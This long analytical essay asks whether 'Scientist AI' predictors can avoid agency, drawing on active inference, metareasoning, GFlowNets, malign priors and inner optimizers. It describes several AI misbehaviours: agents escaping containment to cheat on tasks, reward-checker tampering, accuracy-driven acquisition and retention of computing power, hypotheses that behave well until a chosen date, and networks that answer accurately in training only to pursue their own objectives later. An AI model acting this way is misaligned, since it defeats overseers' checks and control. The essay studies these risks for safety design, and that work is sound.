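If the system's expectation is weak, the system revises it to match the reading, and acting would reduce the error very little. When the expectation is strong enough to resist revision, only heating the room to 21°C will remove the error. But the same expectation that leads the system to act also makes it estimate, wrongly, that the room is already at almost 21°C.

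### What planning adds to inference

More recent versions of active inference score plans by their expected free energy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define it for a plan *u* as

*G*(*u*) = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

Risk is the divergence between the states the plan is likely to produce and a preference distribution over states. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about observations even if the system knew the state and the parameters of its model. Novelty is how much the system is expected to learn about those parameters from the plan. The system favours plans with lower scores, which are those that lead to preferred states, clear observations and new knowledge.

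In the earlier planning example, repairs A, B and C get the machine running with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the preference distribution gives "running" 0.9 and "stopped" 0.1, their risks are 1.76, 0.31 and 1.03. If the repairs don't differ in other respects, the system chooses them with probabilities 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28. If the preferences are reversed, these probabilities become 0.43, 0.20 and 0.37. A is now the most likely choice although the facts about the repairs haven't changed, so risk is a planning score by the earlier test.

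With a flat preference of 0.5 for each state, the system still favours one action. The risks become 0.37, 0.02 and 0.08, and it chooses B, which has the lowest risk because its result is the hardest to predict. If ambiguity and novelty were included, the system would also seek information. Such an agent can therefore have no preferred outcome and still choose actions for their effects on the world, so removing a curious agent's preferences would not turn it into a Predictor.

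The companion paper by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, sets out what one must add to ordinary inference. It starts from the free energy *F* of a model that already includes preferences. Minimizing this alone gives only marginal inference. The full objective, with *x* for states, *y* for observations, *a* for actions and θ for unknown parameters, is to minimize

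*F* + Σₜ *H*(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁) + Σₜ [ 2*H*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ, θ) − *H*(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) − *H*(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ) ].

The first sum is Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' planning correction, which removes the action entropy. The bracket contains the epistemic corrections. Its observation terms penalize ambiguity and reward novelty, and its state term makes the system match its preference distribution instead of just maximizing expected reward. For example, under the 0.9 preference, a repair certain to work has a risk of 0.11, while one that works 90% of the time has a risk of zero. Without the state term, the certain repair scores better, with 0.11 against 0.33 for the other.

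Nuijten and colleagues tested the objective in three grid worlds, where it outperformed versions that lacked either the planning correction or the epistemic ones. An earlier method found the useful sensing actions in the worlds where an action could improve what the agent was able to observe, but missed them where sensing was useful only for learning about hidden parameters. The comparison supports the claim that the corrections serve different purposes, though success in small grid worlds doesn't show that the objective would work at scale.

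The perceptual system takes its observations as given and adjusts only its beliefs. The acting system also evaluates possible future observations, minimizes over actions, and includes preferences in its model. Something must then carry out the chosen action. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that solving a "value-free" inference problem, one without preferences, does not by itself produce adaptive behaviour.

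They also compare two places to put the value. Levine's framework adds a separate success variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased. Active inference usually builds the value into the model's expectations about observations, so the model predicts that preferred outcomes will occur. This difference matters to anyone who wants an unbiased predictor, because deleting the success variable leaves an accurate model of the world, whereas a model that mixes forecasts with preferences may have no separate part to delete.

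### Do these accounts smuggle in desires?

Some proponents of active inference say the theory doesn't need desires, because a desired outcome is just one that the agent expects in advance. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit, which means that a belief should change to match the world, while the world should change to match a desire.

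Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, doubt that one state can be both a belief and a desire. A person reaching for a mug has to represent where their hand is and where they want it to be. If a single prediction represents both, the brain must give it great weight to produce the movement, which reduces the weight of the sensory evidence that could correct it. Yet people monitor and adjust their movements as they make them, as *Active inference and speech motor control* also points out. Yon and colleagues add that people with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, which is hard to explain if wanting is a kind of expecting.

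*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) defends the predictive approach by proposing that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, called "first priors". This may explain why some predictions lead to action and others don't. But in the thermometer example, prioritizing a prediction made the estimate wrong, so this kind of account also has to explain how the creature keeps an accurate view of its present state.

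Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the dispute conflates two theories. The theory with optimistic expectations doesn't posit desires, but it has trouble explaining how people learn new values. The theory with expected free energy does posit desires but calls them something else. Standard implementations store beliefs about the environment in two matrices, A and B, and preferred outcomes in a third, C. If C favours seeing red but the agent finds only blue wherever it goes, the agent learns to expect blue while still preferring red.

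Defenders can answer that C is also a probability distribution, and therefore a belief. Junker and colleagues reply that a "belief" in this technical sense has no fixed direction of fit, because the direction depends on how the system uses the distribution. They also discuss an attempt to learn C from experience by Bayesian updating, as if it were an ordinary belief. In simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to prefer the obstacles.

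Their argument is convincing for expected free energy, because C affects which action the agent takes and evidence about the world doesn't change it. It is less decisive for optimistic expectations, where one number is both forecast and target. An engineer could supply evidence to test whether an expectation works as a forecast or a goal. An expectation of 21°C that is only a forecast should change after enough readings of 17°C, while one that works as a goal will not. The neutral prior that Bengio and colleagues require of the Scientist AI is partly a defence against expectations that don't change with evidence.

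### A predictor's hypotheses about itself

Critics of the 2025 Scientist AI proposal disputed its claim that the system would have no situational awareness or persistent goals. They argued that a sufficiently powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to a persistent goal could then arise wherever its model of the world is wrong, even if nobody had hidden a goal in the predictor. One critic added that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player once somebody uses its ratings to choose moves.

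The first part of the objection seems right, and Bengio and colleagues more or less concede it in their later design. They now expect an honest Predictor to model other agents' planning and deception and to forecast the effects of its own deployed outputs. They reply that these forecasts are "predictions about the world, not choices made to bring about a preferred outcome". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The player's knowledge that he is on the team does no harm by itself, but he also has a way to affect the result and an incentive to be proved right. Consequence invariance is meant to remove that incentive.

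The best version of the reply considers whether the program's answers would change if people responded to them differently. Suppose technicians usually carry out whichever repair the program names, then start doing the opposite. A program whose goal was repair B would change its answer to get that repair. An honest predictor asked about the fault would still give B a probability of 0.55, because the technicians' habits don't affect which part broke. Its answers may have effects, but it doesn't adjust them to secure those effects. The test is less clear for self-fulfilling forecasts, where an honest answer also depends on how people respond.

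This also partly answers the point about chess, because the program would rate moves the same way even if nobody played them. That does little to reassure someone worried about the program combined with whatever plays the moves.

The claim about mismatches with reality is harder to dismiss. Suppose a Predictor consistently underestimates the harm its own answers cause. The guardrail would then release too many of them, and the error would push events in one direction for as long as it lasted. This involves no desire, and training that ignores consequences does not steer the error toward any particular result. But an accidental bias could still do a great deal of damage, and this one would affect the harm estimates the guardrail relies on.

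Self-knowledge also increases the danger from any goal that arises in some other way. A network with a hidden objective could use knowledge of who reads its answers, and which answers the guardrail checks, to pursue it. Developers can't simply withhold that knowledge, because the Predictor needs much of it to estimate the harm its answers might do.

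## Choosing which computation to run next

A Predictor that can identify its weakest estimates can use that information to choose what to compute next. Every iterative method needs a way to choose which hypothesis to develop, what to sample and when to stop. A fixed rule can make these choices, as in the Metropolis algorithm, which makes random proposals until someone stops it. A more efficient system would compare the available steps and take the one likely to help most. That comparison looks like planning, and it happens inside the inference, so a defender of pure predictors can't attribute it to a user or the surrounding software.

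### The value of another step

Suppose a system gives a statement a probability of 0.5, and one more step of reasoning has a 40% chance of settling whether the statement is true. If the system stops now, its expected squared error is 0.25. If it takes the step, its expected squared error will be 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.25 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.15. The step therefore reduces expected error by 0.10, so it is worth taking if the penalty for the extra computation is less than 0.10 in the same units.

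Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea of the value of computation in a 1991 book. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu 1999) summarizes their account. A computation's benefit is the utility of the action the system chooses after it, minus the utility of the action it would otherwise have taken. A computation that can't change the choice therefore has no benefit, even if it reveals a lot. A computation's value is its benefit minus the utility lost by taking time to run it. An ideal controller keeps running the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, then acts.

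*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) models the choice of which computation to run next as a Markov decision process, the kind of model Levine used for planning. The state is the list of results so far, and the actions are to run another computation or to stop. Each computation subtracts a fixed amount from the total reward, and stopping adds the expected utility of the best choice available at that point.

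A controller that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose two lemmas would together settle the statement, but either one alone leaves its probability at 0.5, and proving each carries a penalty of 0.05. A one-step controller stops because the first proof has a penalty and no immediate benefit, while a two-step controller continues because proving both removes an error of 0.25 for a total penalty of 0.10. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the one-step policy would, and that its average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. With a penalty of 0.02, that allows an average of at most 12.5 steps on the statement. A single run can still go on much longer if the evidence keeps bringing the probability back to 0.5, so a developer who wants a firm limit has to impose one separately.

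Working out the best sequence of computations is usually intractable. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that a good reasoner would often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would reach the same solution after more computation. Practical systems use approximations. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* describes an early example, Protos, which controlled how precisely it inferred probabilities and when it stopped inferring and acted. Developers can also train a network to choose the computations. The network may work better than a hand-written rule, but it is harder to inspect.

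### Planning for accuracy

A controller of this kind meets most definitions of a planner. It has a set of actions, a model of their outcomes and a way to score those outcomes, and it may look many steps ahead. If agency means choosing actions for their expected outcomes, the controller has some agency.

However, its actions are internal. *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes that computations have no external effects, so each one only uses up resources until the system acts. Hay and colleagues use the same point to criticize Go programs that choose simulations with methods designed for slot machines. Every trial on a slot machine costs money, so it makes sense to avoid options that look bad. A Go program that simulates a terrible move loses only a little time and may gain useful information.

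The outcome it pursues also need not depend on what anyone wants. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that if the final output is a probability distribution scored by the logarithmic rule, the value of one more step, before subtracting a penalty for taking it, equals the information the step is expected to provide about the answer. For the statement with probability 0.5, this is 0.4 × log 2, or 0.28 nats. If the final output is a decision, the value of a step does depend on what somebody wants from the decision.

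The example of the stopped machine shows the difference. Suppose the program has a long log that it has only partly analysed. It could analyse one part to find out whether the fault is A, or another part to find out whether it is C. The owner will then either restart the machine, with a loss of 1 if this damages it, or wait for a technician, with a fixed loss.

| What the step settles | Information about the fault | Value if waiting costs 0.3 | Value if waiting costs 0.6 |
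|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the fault is A | 0.63 nats | 0.027 | 0.095 |
| Whether the fault is C | 0.40 nats | 0 | 0 |

The earlier test was whether a score would change if wishes changed and the facts stayed the same. The decision values would, because they depend on the cost of waiting, but the information figures would not. Settling whether the fault is C provides a good deal of information but never changes what the owner should do. Tuisov shows that mismatches between information and decision value can be arbitrarily large, so a controller that ignores wishes may waste much of its computation. Someone also has to choose the questions and how heavily to penalize computing, and those choices do reflect wishes.

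By LawZero's definition, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another. Accuracy is how well an answer matches a fact. If a controller's steps don't change the fact, it can only improve accuracy by improving the answer. Tuisov's definition includes this condition, because it excludes any internal action that changes the external world.

The bank-run example shows what happens without that condition. The honest forecast was 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Suppose the controller can release an interim forecast as one of its steps. Releasing 0 lowers the true probability of a run to 0.10, and the system can then give 0.10 as its final answer in private, with an expected error of 0.09. The controller would value the release at 0.16, the reduction in expected error. That is more than the value of the honest step in the opening example, even though nobody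 gave the controller a preference about banks.

The controller also depends on correct updating. The earlier program that wrote "The fault is B" treated its own sentence as an expert's testimony and raised its probability for B from 0.55 to 0.91. Calculated from the new probability, its expected squared error on whether the fault is B fell from 0.25 to 0.08, but the actual expected error rose to 0.38. A controller that judges steps by how confident they leave the system would favour this mistake, since writing a sentence takes almost no computation. The system would then be choosing steps that make it wrongly confident, without trying to affect anything outside itself.

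### Building hypotheses piece by piece

There are usually too many useful hypotheses to list, so a system has to assemble them. Generative flow networks, which Yoshua Bengio helped to develop, assemble each one piece by piece. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the finished hypotheses are samples from the posterior.

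Suppose the machine has a worn belt, a blown fuse or both, and the product of prior and likelihood is 0.07 for the belt alone, 0.12 for the fuse alone and 0.03 for both. We can treat these as amounts of water, with a total of 0.22 units flowing out from an empty hypothesis. The network can reach "both" by adding either the belt or the fuse first, so we send half of the 0.03 units along each route. Then 0.085 units flow through "worn belt", of which 0.07 stop there and 0.015 continue to "both". The network should therefore add the belt first with probability 0.085/0.22, or 0.39, and then stop with probability 0.82. Multiplying these gives 0.32, the posterior probability that only the belt is at fault.

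*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin and Naumov, 2023) shows that this training task can be restated as reinforcement learning in which the learner gets a bonus for acting randomly. Without that bonus, the learner in the example would build "blown fuse" every time. The restatement also needs a specially designed reward. If the learner receives the logarithm of the product when it finishes, its best policy takes each route with probability proportional to the product. "Both" then counts twice, because two routes lead to it, and gets a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.14. Subtracting log 2 from the reward on each of those routes corrects this. The confusion of luck with choice in Levine's original method can't arise here, because each building step has only one possible result.

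The connection is useful in practice, since Tiapkin and Naumov found that standard algorithms for this kind of reinforcement learning were competitive with established ways of training flow networks. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) lists work by Deleu and colleagues among the papers that draw the connection, and notes that the objective differs from that of standard reinforcement learning.

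A developer can therefore train a posterior sampler with reinforcement learning and describe it using the words "policy", "action" and "reward". These words are poor evidence of agency here, because the reward is only the product of a prior and a likelihood. But the equivalence with reinforcement learning holds for any positive reward. If someone replaced that product with a number that grows with expected profit, the same code would assemble business plans and favour the more profitable ones. The equivalence also describes only the behaviour that perfect training would produce, not how a real network computes its choices.

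### Does the Explainer need to be neutral?

A flow network would suit the Scientist AI's Explainer, which proposes latent statements for the Predictor to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues define the Explainer as a trained generative model that can also add a structure, such as a chain, showing how to factor the statements' joint probability into conditional probabilities.

The Explainer proposes statements during training as well as at run time. In training, the Predictor assigns them probabilities and learns from how well they help explain the data. When a record says that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must also propose the claim itself, because otherwise the Predictor might learn only what people say.

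Fornasiere and colleagues compare the two parts to a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trustworthy verifier. In the theory of proof systems, a verifier can use a prover's advice without trusting it because the verifier's rules guarantee a low chance of accepting a false proof, whoever wrote it. The Predictor, however, is a trained network, and its accuracy may depend on who chooses the questions.

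Suppose the true probability that a restart causes damage is 0.46, and the Predictor misjudges one in a hundred of the available statements so badly that averaging over that statement gives 0.20. If the Explainer picks statements at random, the expected answer is off by less than 0.003. If the Explainer has learned to find the misjudged statements, the answer is 0.20, and averaging over ten such proposals still gives 0.20. The Predictor is equally neutral in both cases. Bengio and colleagues argue that unwarranted confidence becomes rare among the queries the system receives in deployment, which doesn't rule out this problem. They acknowledge that queries producing such confidence may still exist, and an Explainer that looked for them could make them common.

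Whether an Explainer would learn to do this depends on its reward. Rewarding proposals that leave the Predictor confident would encourage it, since the Predictor is sometimes confident because it overrates a statement. Rewarding better explanations of the fixed data would mostly discourage it, at least on questions where the data reveal the mistake. Rewarding users' approval or some later result would be the most worrying, because the Explainer could then learn which of the Predictor's errors lead to that outcome.

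The training objective is a partial defence because it penalizes inconsistencies, such as when averaging over a misjudged statement gives 0.20 but the direct answer is 0.46. An Explainer that finds these inconsistencies during training would be useful, because training could then correct the Predictor's errors. The danger comes from errors that remain after training. The scaffold could withhold both the direct answer and the average if they disagree, but this wouldn't catch an error that affects both in the same way.

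LawZero's claim that only the Predictor must be neutral is therefore too strong when applied to training. The Explainer may propose false, biased or self-serving statements, but its reward should not depend on what happens after deployment. The 2026 paper can be read as already requiring this, since it uses the Predictor's symbol for the full prediction, including any average over the Explainer's proposals. The Explainer could also influence users directly, because the system can show them the latent statements as an explanation. A misleading argument might persuade a reader even if the Predictor gave it little weight.

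### Rewarding correct answers

Many recent language models learned to reason by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes intermediate steps and a final answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the sequences that led to correct answers more likely. Developers have applied the same method to forecasting, using questions about events whose outcomes are already known. A model trained this way learns a policy for choosing its next reasoning step, much like the controllers above, although nobody gives it an explicit formula for the value of a step.

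If the answers are fixed, this reward is more like a likelihood than a measure of outcomes in the world, because nothing the model writes can change the solution of an equation or the result of last year's election. Rewarding the model for matching fixed answers therefore doesn't obviously violate consequence invariance.

The form of the reward still matters. If a model gets 1 for naming the machine's true fault and 0 otherwise, its best policy is to name B every time, and it gains nothing by reporting that B's probability is only 0.55. Such training would not teach the model to report the posterior, which is the Scientist AI's target. Penalizing the squared error of a stated probability would make 0.55 the best report. Under either reward, the intermediate steps need not be true, so training will reinforce a false argument that tends to end in the right answer. In the Scientist AI's design,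 by contrast, the Predictor has to assign a probability to each latent statement.

Such a reward can become a reward for changing the world in two ways. The first occurs when a model's forecasts are published before the events happen and scored later in training. The forecaster of bank runs again has an incentive to influence the outcome. Using only questions that were resolved before the forecasts were made avoids this.

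The other is the checking program. Training rewards whatever the checker marks as correct, and a model that can run code near the checker may be able to change the mark without solving the problem. The incidents Bengio described in September 2026, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, show that this concern is practical. Even a task with a fixed, purely factual answer can reward action if the system can reach the checker.

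### When a step reaches the world

The formula for the value of a computation applies unchanged to an experiment, since both use resources and return a result. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper about agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise weighs benefits against resources used for reasoning, tool use and gathering evidence. It notes that not all of these are internal, because getting an observation may require interacting with the environment, and one tool may both return information and carry out actions.

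Suppose the diagnostic program can restart the machine as one of its steps. Damage is much more likely under A than under B, so seeing whether the restart does damage would help identify the fault. The expected information is 0.22 nats, almost a quarter of the program's uncertainty about the fault. A controller that scores steps by information would score the restart highly if it took little computing time. The 0.46 probability of damage would not affect the score unless someone had included a penalty for it.

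Data collection raises the same problem in milder forms. Reading a stored file changes almost nothing outside the computer. Querying an outside database leaves a record and may reveal what the system is investigating, and asking a person a question may change what that person does.

Acquiring computing power differs from running an experiment because it needn't provide any information itself. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of a thousand open questions, and each step on a question has an independent 40% chance of settling it. If each step carries a penalty of 0.12, no question is worth working on. If new processors cut the penalty to 0.04, the system can settle each question in 2.5 steps on average, incurring a total penalty of 0.10 to remove an error of 0.25. The processors are then worth up to 150 in units of squared error. A controller whose only goal is accuracy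 would buy them if it had that option, and it would benefit from preventing others from taking them away.

This is the old argument about power-seeking, applied to accuracy. Consequence invariance is meant to address this problem in the Predictor. For a controller, a simpler precaution is to fix the computing budget and the list of permitted steps in advance, and to exclude from the list any step that could change either.

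### Does good science require an agent?

Scientists run experiments, choose what to measure and follow up surprises. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI system would have to do the same, that tool use often relies on loops that resemble planning, and that a system without agency would lose out to systems with it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI does not perform experiments itself and has no goal of understanding more than it can deduce from past data. This seems to concede part of the objection.

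The reply is that the scaffold or human researchers can search, look things up and run other operations under explicit criteria, while the Predictor, which must stay honest, only supplies probabilities. Bengio and colleagues permit tool use if it reduces the approximation error on the current query, if the Predictor uses the results only as information to condition on, and if it doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. New documents must first go through the process that separates claims from facts. If a learned component selects the tool calls, the criterion for a successful call should be whether it improves the Predictor's training objective, regardless of its other effects.

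That last condition is strict, because the objective concerns only the posterior given a fixed dataset. Running a proof checker can bring the Predictor closer to that posterior, since the result already follows from what the system has, but restarting the machine can't, because the posterior given the old data stays at 0.55 for B whatever the restart shows. A component trained on this criterion would have no incentive to experiment. It would also get no credit for finding a useful new document, so the scaffold would need a different criterion for gathering evidence.

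The same condition does not protect against the component acquiring computing power, because more computing power does bring the Predictor closer to the posterior. The component's reward encourages this acquisition, so the safeguard has to be a limit on what the component can do.

For a single experiment, the scaffold's criterion could be short and easy to audit. The scaffold might choose the experiment with the highest expected information among those whose estimated harm is below a threshold, which would exclude the restart if damage to the machine counts as harm. A criterion for a research programme that lasts months is harder to write down, because each experiment depends on earlier results and the work involves budgets, instruments and other people. If developers used a learned planner for this, the agency would again be in a network's weights, but that network would be outside the Predictor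 and not covered by the guarantees of Bengio and colleagues. The Predictor's harm estimates would then have to remain accurate for experiments chosen by a capable planner, which might learn to favour those whose harm the Predictor underestimates.

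## Agents represented or selected inside the inference

Designers at least know about a learned planner that runs a research programme from outside the Predictor. They may not know about other planners that might arise inside the inference. To predict a chess master's next move, a Predictor may have to work out what a strong player would do. One of its hypotheses may describe a scheming agent that produced the data. The network that carries out the inference may also have learned to pursue an objective of its own, which would make it an inner optimizer.

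These possibilities need different defences. A Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would have no objective of its own, but it would still model chess masters and could still assign some probability to the scheming agent.

### Predicting someone who plans

Suppose a Predictor must estimate the probability that a chess master will move her queen in a position that no recorded game contains. An accurate network may have to look ahead through possible replies, as the master does, and find the move most likely to win. This is action search, because it scores moves by the outcomes they lead to. But the best move is only an intermediate result in estimating the probability. If moving the queen is best and this master finds the best move 80% of the time, the Predictor should output 0.8.

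The preference in this calculation belongs to the master. If she is playing a small child and wants to lose, the Predictor should look for a plausible losing move instead. By the earlier test, a planning score depends on somebody's wishes as well as on the facts. Here the master's wishes are among the facts because they help determine what she will do. The Predictor's answer should not depend on any preference the developer, the user or the network may have about whether she wins.

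Predicting what a successful engineer designed comes closer to planning. Suppose a user asks what design an engineer produced, given that the bridge carried twice the load of any earlier one. The Predictor's answer may be a workable plan that the user can build from, even though the Predictor has no goal concerning the bridge.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues examine this way of using predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Their main worry is that a model asked for work beyond human ability may predict what a dangerous AI system would write, because such a system is the most likely author. Suppose that human engineers produce 99% of designs and an AI system with harmful aims produces 1%. At an ordinary task, half of the human designs and 90% of the AI's succeed, so learning that a design succeeded raises the probability that the AI produced it only from 0.01 to 0.02. At a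 task where one in a thousand human designs and half of the AI's succeed, that probability rises to 0.83. The Predictor would then be right to describe the sort of design this system would produce, including any hidden flaw.

The design becomes dangerous when somebody builds it. Users can reduce the danger by asking only for work that people could plausibly have done, or by specifying circumstances in which the author is probably human. With either precaution, they give up some of the capability that made the question attractive.

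The Scientist AI offers some protection because its Predictor gives probabilities for statements and doesn't write designs. But a program could recover a design by querying the Predictor many times. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Predictor retains enough information to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For any unfinished text, the program can request the probability of the statement that a particular token comes next. If it kept choosing tokens this way, it would write out the engineer's design. This use is again outside the safety guarantees.

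Cohen and Hutter consider a simpler case in *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* (2025). They argue that a system that imitates people accurately is unlikely to cause human extinction, because the people it imitates are unlikely to do so. They also reply to arguments that a subroutine within the imitator could take over its behaviour. Their conclusion applies much better to imitating an engineer's ordinary work than to imitating work conditioned on a success that almost no engineer achieves. It also does not rule out lesser harms. Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, worry that systems trained on human text may copy drives such as self-preservation.

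### A hypothesis with motives of its own

Suppose a Predictor has two explanations for its data, and someone asks whether a proposed experiment will cause serious harm. An honest hypothesis takes 40 bits to write down and gives harm a probability of 0.9. A strategic hypothesis takes 50 bits and gives harm a probability of 0. It describes an agent that has supplied accurate data so far and now wants the experiment to go ahead. If each additional bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the honest hypothesis starts out 1,024 times more probable.

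The result depends on how well each hypothesis fits the data. One bit of better fit means that the likelihood is twice as high.

| How much better the strategic hypothesis fits | Its posterior probability | Average probability of harm | Answer from the best hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 10 bits | 0.50 | 0.45 | Tied |
| 12 bits | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 20 bits | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |

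Averaging limits the damage as long as the honest hypothesis keeps a substantial share of the probability. When the strategic hypothesis has an advantage of 12 bits, the average still gives some warning, but a search that keeps only the best hypothesis reports no danger. Sampling falls in between, since five draws from the posterior would miss the honest hypothesis about a third of the time. A more cautious guardrail could use the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis with at least a tenth of the probability. It would still report 0.9 here, but it would also block many harmless experiments.

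Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that even for an ideal reasoner, a scheming agent could explain the data better than the truth does. His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff. This prior treats every program for a fixed, simple computer as a hypothesis about the data, and gives a program that is *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Christiano claims that the prior is "malign" because agents living inside some of the programs would manipulate its predictions.

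The argument requires that some short programs contain intelligent life. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, points out that specifying a lawful universe takes very few bits. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has extremely simple rules and can produce very rich patterns. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, adds conditions that make this requirement harder to meet. Life has to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment in a universe's history can take a lot of bits. The program also can't have an intelligence written into it, because specifying the real observer directly would then take fewer bits.

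These beings must also want to influence people in other universes who rely on the prior. They would never find out whether they had succeeded, and Wyeth suspects that caring about such influence is a philosophical mistake. Defenders answer that only a few of them need to care. If a civilization tried this with a probability of 1%, the hypothesis would lose less than 7 bits. A critic objected that a supposedly rational civilization would then be choosing its projects at random, and that each such assumption makes the beings' intelligence matter less. Defenders reply that random choice is only one of the beings' options, so they should do at least as well by choosing deliberately.

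They then need a way to do it, and many readers find this step confusing. The writer nostalgebraist objected in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. A commenter on that post granted that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the reasoner it targets, but pointed out that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem has many algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency.

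Another objection is that the beings can't tell which events in their universe the program will output as its prediction. If the rule that selects the output is independent of everything they can observe, their intelligence doesn't help them guess it. Defenders reply that the honest hypothesis also needs a complicated rule, to pick out the readings of one camera on one planet. The beings can also put their message in many places at once, including conspicuous ones such as the most energetic events in their universe. This reply seems plausible, but nobody has counted the rules, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

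The last step compares program lengths. Wyeth quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who imagines a planet, Predictoria, and a civilization elsewhere, Adversaria, that runs a trillion simulations of it. Programs for the real planet and for a simulation both need the laws of physics. The first also needs Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the planet, while the second needs Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to that simulation. Adversaria's technology adds no length because it develops from the starting conditions. If the two programs are about equally long, the trillion simulations together far outweigh the original.

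Wyeth used to think that this could not count as an attack, because if a sound prior gave such simulations a high probability, people ought to take them seriously too. He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't assume that its user is part of the world, so it doesn't favor data seen by an observer over data from inside a star. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify an observer, while Adversaria needs few extra bits because it simulates only worlds with decision-makers.

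He still thinks that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The argument works only if all of its conditions hold, and even then Adversaria starts without an overwhelming advantage. Adversaria also loses probability each time an important moment passes without interference, though perhaps too slowly to matter for many years.

### Why a bound on errors may not help

The universal prior is an idealization, but a version that limits the length and running time of the programs is computable. One commenter under Wyeth's post defended this version by citing a standard guarantee that its total expected error, over all the data it receives, exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most about that program's length in bits. Another commenter replied that an agent among the programs could predict well for as long as it liked and make its false prediction when that would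 be most useful.

The example of the two hypotheses supports the second commenter because it shows that a limit on total error restricts how often a system can be badly wrong, but not how much damage one mistake can do. Suppose the strategic hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.80, so the system puts the chance of harm at 0.18. The experiment goes ahead and causes harm. The system's logarithmic score on this event is 2.3 bits worse than the honest hypothesis's, which uses up little of a 40-bit allowance. The strategic hypothesis drops to zero probability only after the harm has occurred.

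Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the Scientist AI a broad prior that favours short descriptions of causal models. They argue that few of these models would contain the machinery for a complicated harmful plan. If a malicious agent did dominate the explanations, they say, people could discover it by examining the explanations, and the guardrail would become more cautious because it would predict that the agent would cause harm.

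This works if the hypothesis places the agent in the world and predicts its crimes, but the strategic hypothesis in the example predicts that the experiment is safe. Examining the explanations might still reveal that hypothesis, but the harm estimate would not. Another requirement, that every future causal mechanism must already have operated in the past, excludes a law of nature that changes on a chosen date. It doesn't clearly exclude an agent whose policy has always been to behave well until a certain date, because that policy can be a single unchanging mechanism.

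The safety theorem would also not cover a prior corrupted in this way. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so a Predictor that reported 0.18 in the example would be perfectly accurate by their standard. They state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

### When training produces an optimizer

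An inner optimizer is a feature of the trained network, so it could exist and give false answers even if the posterior contained no scheming agents.

Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that training would be more likely to produce a network that does its own search if the task is so varied that a general search procedure works better than a large collection of stored responses. They also expected this to be more likely if training favours compact networks, since a search procedure can replace many special rules. The network also needs enough capacity and running time to search, and training has to be able to reach such a network by small improvements. Penalizing computation, or building a search procedure into the system by hand, should make learned search less useful.

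A capable Predictor meets most of the conditions for learned search, because it has to answer questions on every subject and benefits from extra steps of computation. But most of the search it needs is for good explanations, and the danger comes from search that serves a different objective.

Hubinger and colleagues gave further conditions for deception. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the current training step, understand that training is selecting it by some standard, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. It might then answer accurately during training to act on its own objective later. The Scientist AI's lack of memory between queries is only a partial defence against this. Copies of the same network compute the same function, so they could answer consistently across thousands of queries without exchanging messages, much as the two identical diagnostic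 programs did.

During training, an honest network and one that is waiting for a chance to act differently can give the same answers. Which one training produces then depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some networks more easily than others. An unfinished post, *how likely are malign priors over objectives aborted wip*, discusses this argument and agrees that researchers don't understand these biases well.

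Researchers also disagree about whether generating hypotheses efficiently makes inner optimizers more likely. A defender of Bayesian methods argued that if exact Bayesian reasoning, which considers every hypothesis by brute force, is immune to inner optimizers, this must be because it predicts well, not because it wastes computation. On this argument, a more efficient system that skipped only the obviously wrong hypotheses would have nearly the same posterior, so it should be about as safe. A system that skipped plausible hypotheses might be unsafe, but it would also be noticeably less intelligent.

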